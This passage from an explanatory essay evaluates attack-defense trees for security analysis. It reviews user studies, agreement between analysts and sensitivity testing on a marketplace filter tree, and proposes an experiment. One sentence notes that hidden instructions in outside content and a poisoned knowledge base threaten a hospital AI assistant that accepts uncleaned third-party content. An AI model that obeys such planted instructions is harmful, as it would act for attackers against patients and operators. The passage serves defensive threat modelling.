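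Their own experiment avoided technical labels. The participants were 102 undergraduates at Leiden University, 53 in computer science and 49 mostly in law, governance and policy, who had about two and a half months of programming experience on average. Both groups attended the same 90-minute lecture. They could then take an online quiz about existing trees and had four weeks to draw three trees at home: one from given components, one from a written description and one for a scenario of their choice.

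The two groups drew trees of similar size and quality for their own scenarios. Of the 88 students who answered the question, 77 agreed that the trees were useful for communicating attacks. Their answers to factual questions were weaker:

| Questions about | Limited technical background, correct | Computer science, correct |
|---|---|---|
| The root | 91% | 89% |
| Defence nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Leaves | 40% | 70% |
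| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that attack-defense trees are highly effective for both groups. That conclusion fits poorly with the lower half of the table, because people who can't reliably identify the leaves will have trouble checking the numbers on them. The sample is also biased in the trees' favour, because the students who agreed to take part had better course grades than those who didn't.

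*Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one online with 25 people and one in a classroom with 49. Most were computer scientists or engineers. After a short training session, they correctly answered over 90% of yes-or-no questions about trees for familiar crimes such as burgling a house. When they had to add nodes or change a tree, they got 61% right online and 75% in the classroom. They did better at reading trees than at building them, although someone who guesses gets half the yes-or-no questions right. The experiments tested no other notation, so the scores don't show whether a table or a plain list would have worked as well.

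Whether trees or graphs work better may depend on the task. For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs*, Gerritse (2026) showed 36 participants the same scenarios as trees and as graphs. The trees made the attacker's goal and the countermeasures clearer, while the graphs were better for listing attack paths.

### Whether two analysts draw the same tree

One of the Leiden tasks comes close to a test of agreement. The researchers turned an existing tree into a written description and asked the students to reconstruct the tree from it without adding anything. Of the 89 trees submitted, 57 (64%) matched the original on seven counts, such as the number of attack nodes, defence nodes and AND nodes. Most of the others differed from it on only a few of these counts.

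This level of agreement is probably near the upper limit, because the text already contained every step and its place in the tree. Analysts who start from a description of a system also have to think of the steps. The seven counts are also a rough measure, since two trees with equal counts can describe different attacks. Schiele and Gadyatskaya knew of no established measure of the distance between two trees. Inconsistent notation adds to the difficulty. *Evaluating practitioner cyber-security attack graph configuration preferences* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2018) reports more than seventy styles of attack graph and twenty of attack tree, with no standard among them.

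Analysts can avoid these problems by comparing the sets of attacks their trees allow, since Mauw and Oostdijk define a tree's meaning as that set. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both analysts missed. Suppose one analyst lists 12 routes into a system, another lists 10 without seeing the first list, and 8 routes appear on both. The second analyst found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If that analyst also found two thirds of all the routes, there are about 15. Together the two lists contain 14, so about one is missing. If only 4 routes appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 30 routes, and the analysts would have found 18 of them.

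Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that all routes are equally easy to find. Two analysts who both worked from MITRE ATLAS would find many of the same routes and miss the same others, such as the bribe, so the estimate would be too low.

The closest study of how different people analyse the same case used bow-tie diagrams, which put an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, security experts and graduate students modelled the same situation. As a group, the students covered most of the threats and consequences that the experts identified and found additional ones, but any single student may have found far fewer. A marketplace without a security expert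 could therefore have several people draw the tree separately and then merge their results.

Agreement on scores is a separate question, and none of these experiments tested whether people put similar values on the same leaves.

### Checking whether the ranking depends on a guess

An analyst can find out how much a doubtful number matters by varying it over a plausible range and recalculating the tree. In the marketplace tree, the four routes are an altered photo (A), a copy model (B), false user reports (C) and a bribe (D). With one try on each, D is the likeliest to succeed, at 0.5. The table varies one value at a time, with invented ranges:

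| Value that varies | In the tree | Range | Route's chance of success | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chance that an altered photo passes | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.20 | D |
| B: chance of a good copy | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.09 to 0.27 | D |
| B: chance that a photo prepared on it passes | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.06 to 0.36 | D |
| C: chance that false reports work | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | D |
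| D: chance that the bribe works | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | D |
| A: number of photos | 1 | 1 to 100 | 0.05 to 0.994 | A from 14 photos |

Raising the chance for the false reports from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves D first, but letting the seller post a hundred photos moves A from last place to first if the tries are independent. The analyst should therefore find out how many photos a seller can post before refining the estimate for the false reports.

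The lower places in the ranking are less stable. B starts at 0.18 and C at 0.20, so B overtakes C if the chance of a good copy rises from 0.6 to 0.67. This matters to a team that wants to block the two most likely routes, but not to a team with money for only one defence.

The defense the team should choose also depends on the number of photos. With one try per route, stopping the bribe lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds from 0.69 to 0.38. With a hundred photos, stopping the bribe lowers that chance only from 0.998 to 0.996, while stopping the altered photos lowers it to 0.67.

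Varying one value at a time can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. D stays first when either of B's two values changes alone, but if both are at the top of their ranges, B's chance is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is higher than D's. A stricter test puts the leading route at the bottom of its range and all the others at the top. D then falls to 0.3, behind B at 0.54 and C at 0.4, so its first place depends on the values not being unfavourable together. The values are unlikely to all be this unfavourable at once, but if the leading route still comes first in this test, the analyst can stop refining the numbers.

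No such test can reveal a route that is missing from the tree. If the marketplace overlooked a fifth route with a 0.6 chance of success, D would still rank first in every row of the table except the last, although the overlooked route should be first.

### Structure without numbers, and numbers without tests

Those who value trees mainly for their structure can point to the experiments on finding threats and to the students' opinion that trees help communication. Nagaraja and Bahsi write that a list of threats for each component tends to be abstract and makes it hard to see how a threat leads to harm. When they placed the threats to their hospital assistant on paths, they noticed that hidden instructions in outside content and a poisoned knowledge base both depend on the system accepting third-party content without cleaning it. A team can fix that weakness without estimating any probability.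 Schneier also advises analysts to show a tree to colleagues and revise it over time, which helps even if nobody calculates a value for the root.

The opposing argument is that a number at the root encourages people to trust an analysis more than they should. The 0.69 in the marketplace tree depends heavily on a guess about reviewers' honesty, even though it looks like a measurement. Coarse scores can leave most paths tied, and the published success rates used for leaves often measure something other than what the leaf describes. A manager who sees only the final figure can't see these weaknesses.

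Some evidence suggests that people can prefer a method without getting better results from it. Broccia and colleagues describe experiments comparing CORAS, a graphical method for analysing risks, with a textual one. Participants preferred the graphical method but found threats about equally well with both. A later study also found equal performance, but its participants liked the two methods equally.

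The user studies don't settle whether trees should include numbers. The trees in the Leiden experiment had no costs or probabilities, so its favourable results apply to plain diagrams. The concern that numbers create false confidence is also untested, because none of the experiments gave one group a tree with a probability at the root and another group the same tree without it.

### A study that would decide

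An experiment on a machine-learning system, such as the marketplace's filter, could test both claims at once. Researchers would give teams of practitioners the same description of the system and ask them to list the attack routes. They would randomly assign each team to use a written list of threats, a tree without numbers, or a tree with a probability on every leaf. Each team would then choose two of six defences and estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed against them within a month.

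Meanwhile, professional testers who haven't seen the teams' work would attack the real system. Choosing two defences out of six gives only 15 combinations, so the testers could attack the system under each one, with time to adapt. The researchers could then compare each team's forecast with how well its chosen defences performed. They would also count how many of the testers' successful routes appeared in each team's analysis.

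If the benefit comes from the tree structure, both groups with trees should find more of these routes and choose better defences than the group with the list, and the numbers should make little difference. If unvalidated numbers mislead people, the teams that have them should make more confident forecasts without choosing better defences. The numbers could also help, for example by drawing attention to cheap, repeatable attacks.

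Such a study would need more people than the earlier ones. Suppose the testers succeed by ten routes, and teams with a list find five of them on average while teams with a tree find seven, with a standard deviation of two within each group. A study with about 17 teams in each of three groups, or 51 in all, would have an 80% chance of showing the difference between those two groups. If trees helped teams find only one more route, the study would need about 64 teams per group. Researchers could recruit fewer people by having participants work alone, as in most of the student experiments, but security teams usually analyse threats together.

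The researchers could use the same data to measure agreement between teams in a group by comparing their routes and leaf values. If teams that chose the same defences had given the leaves very different values, those values would have had little influence on the choice.
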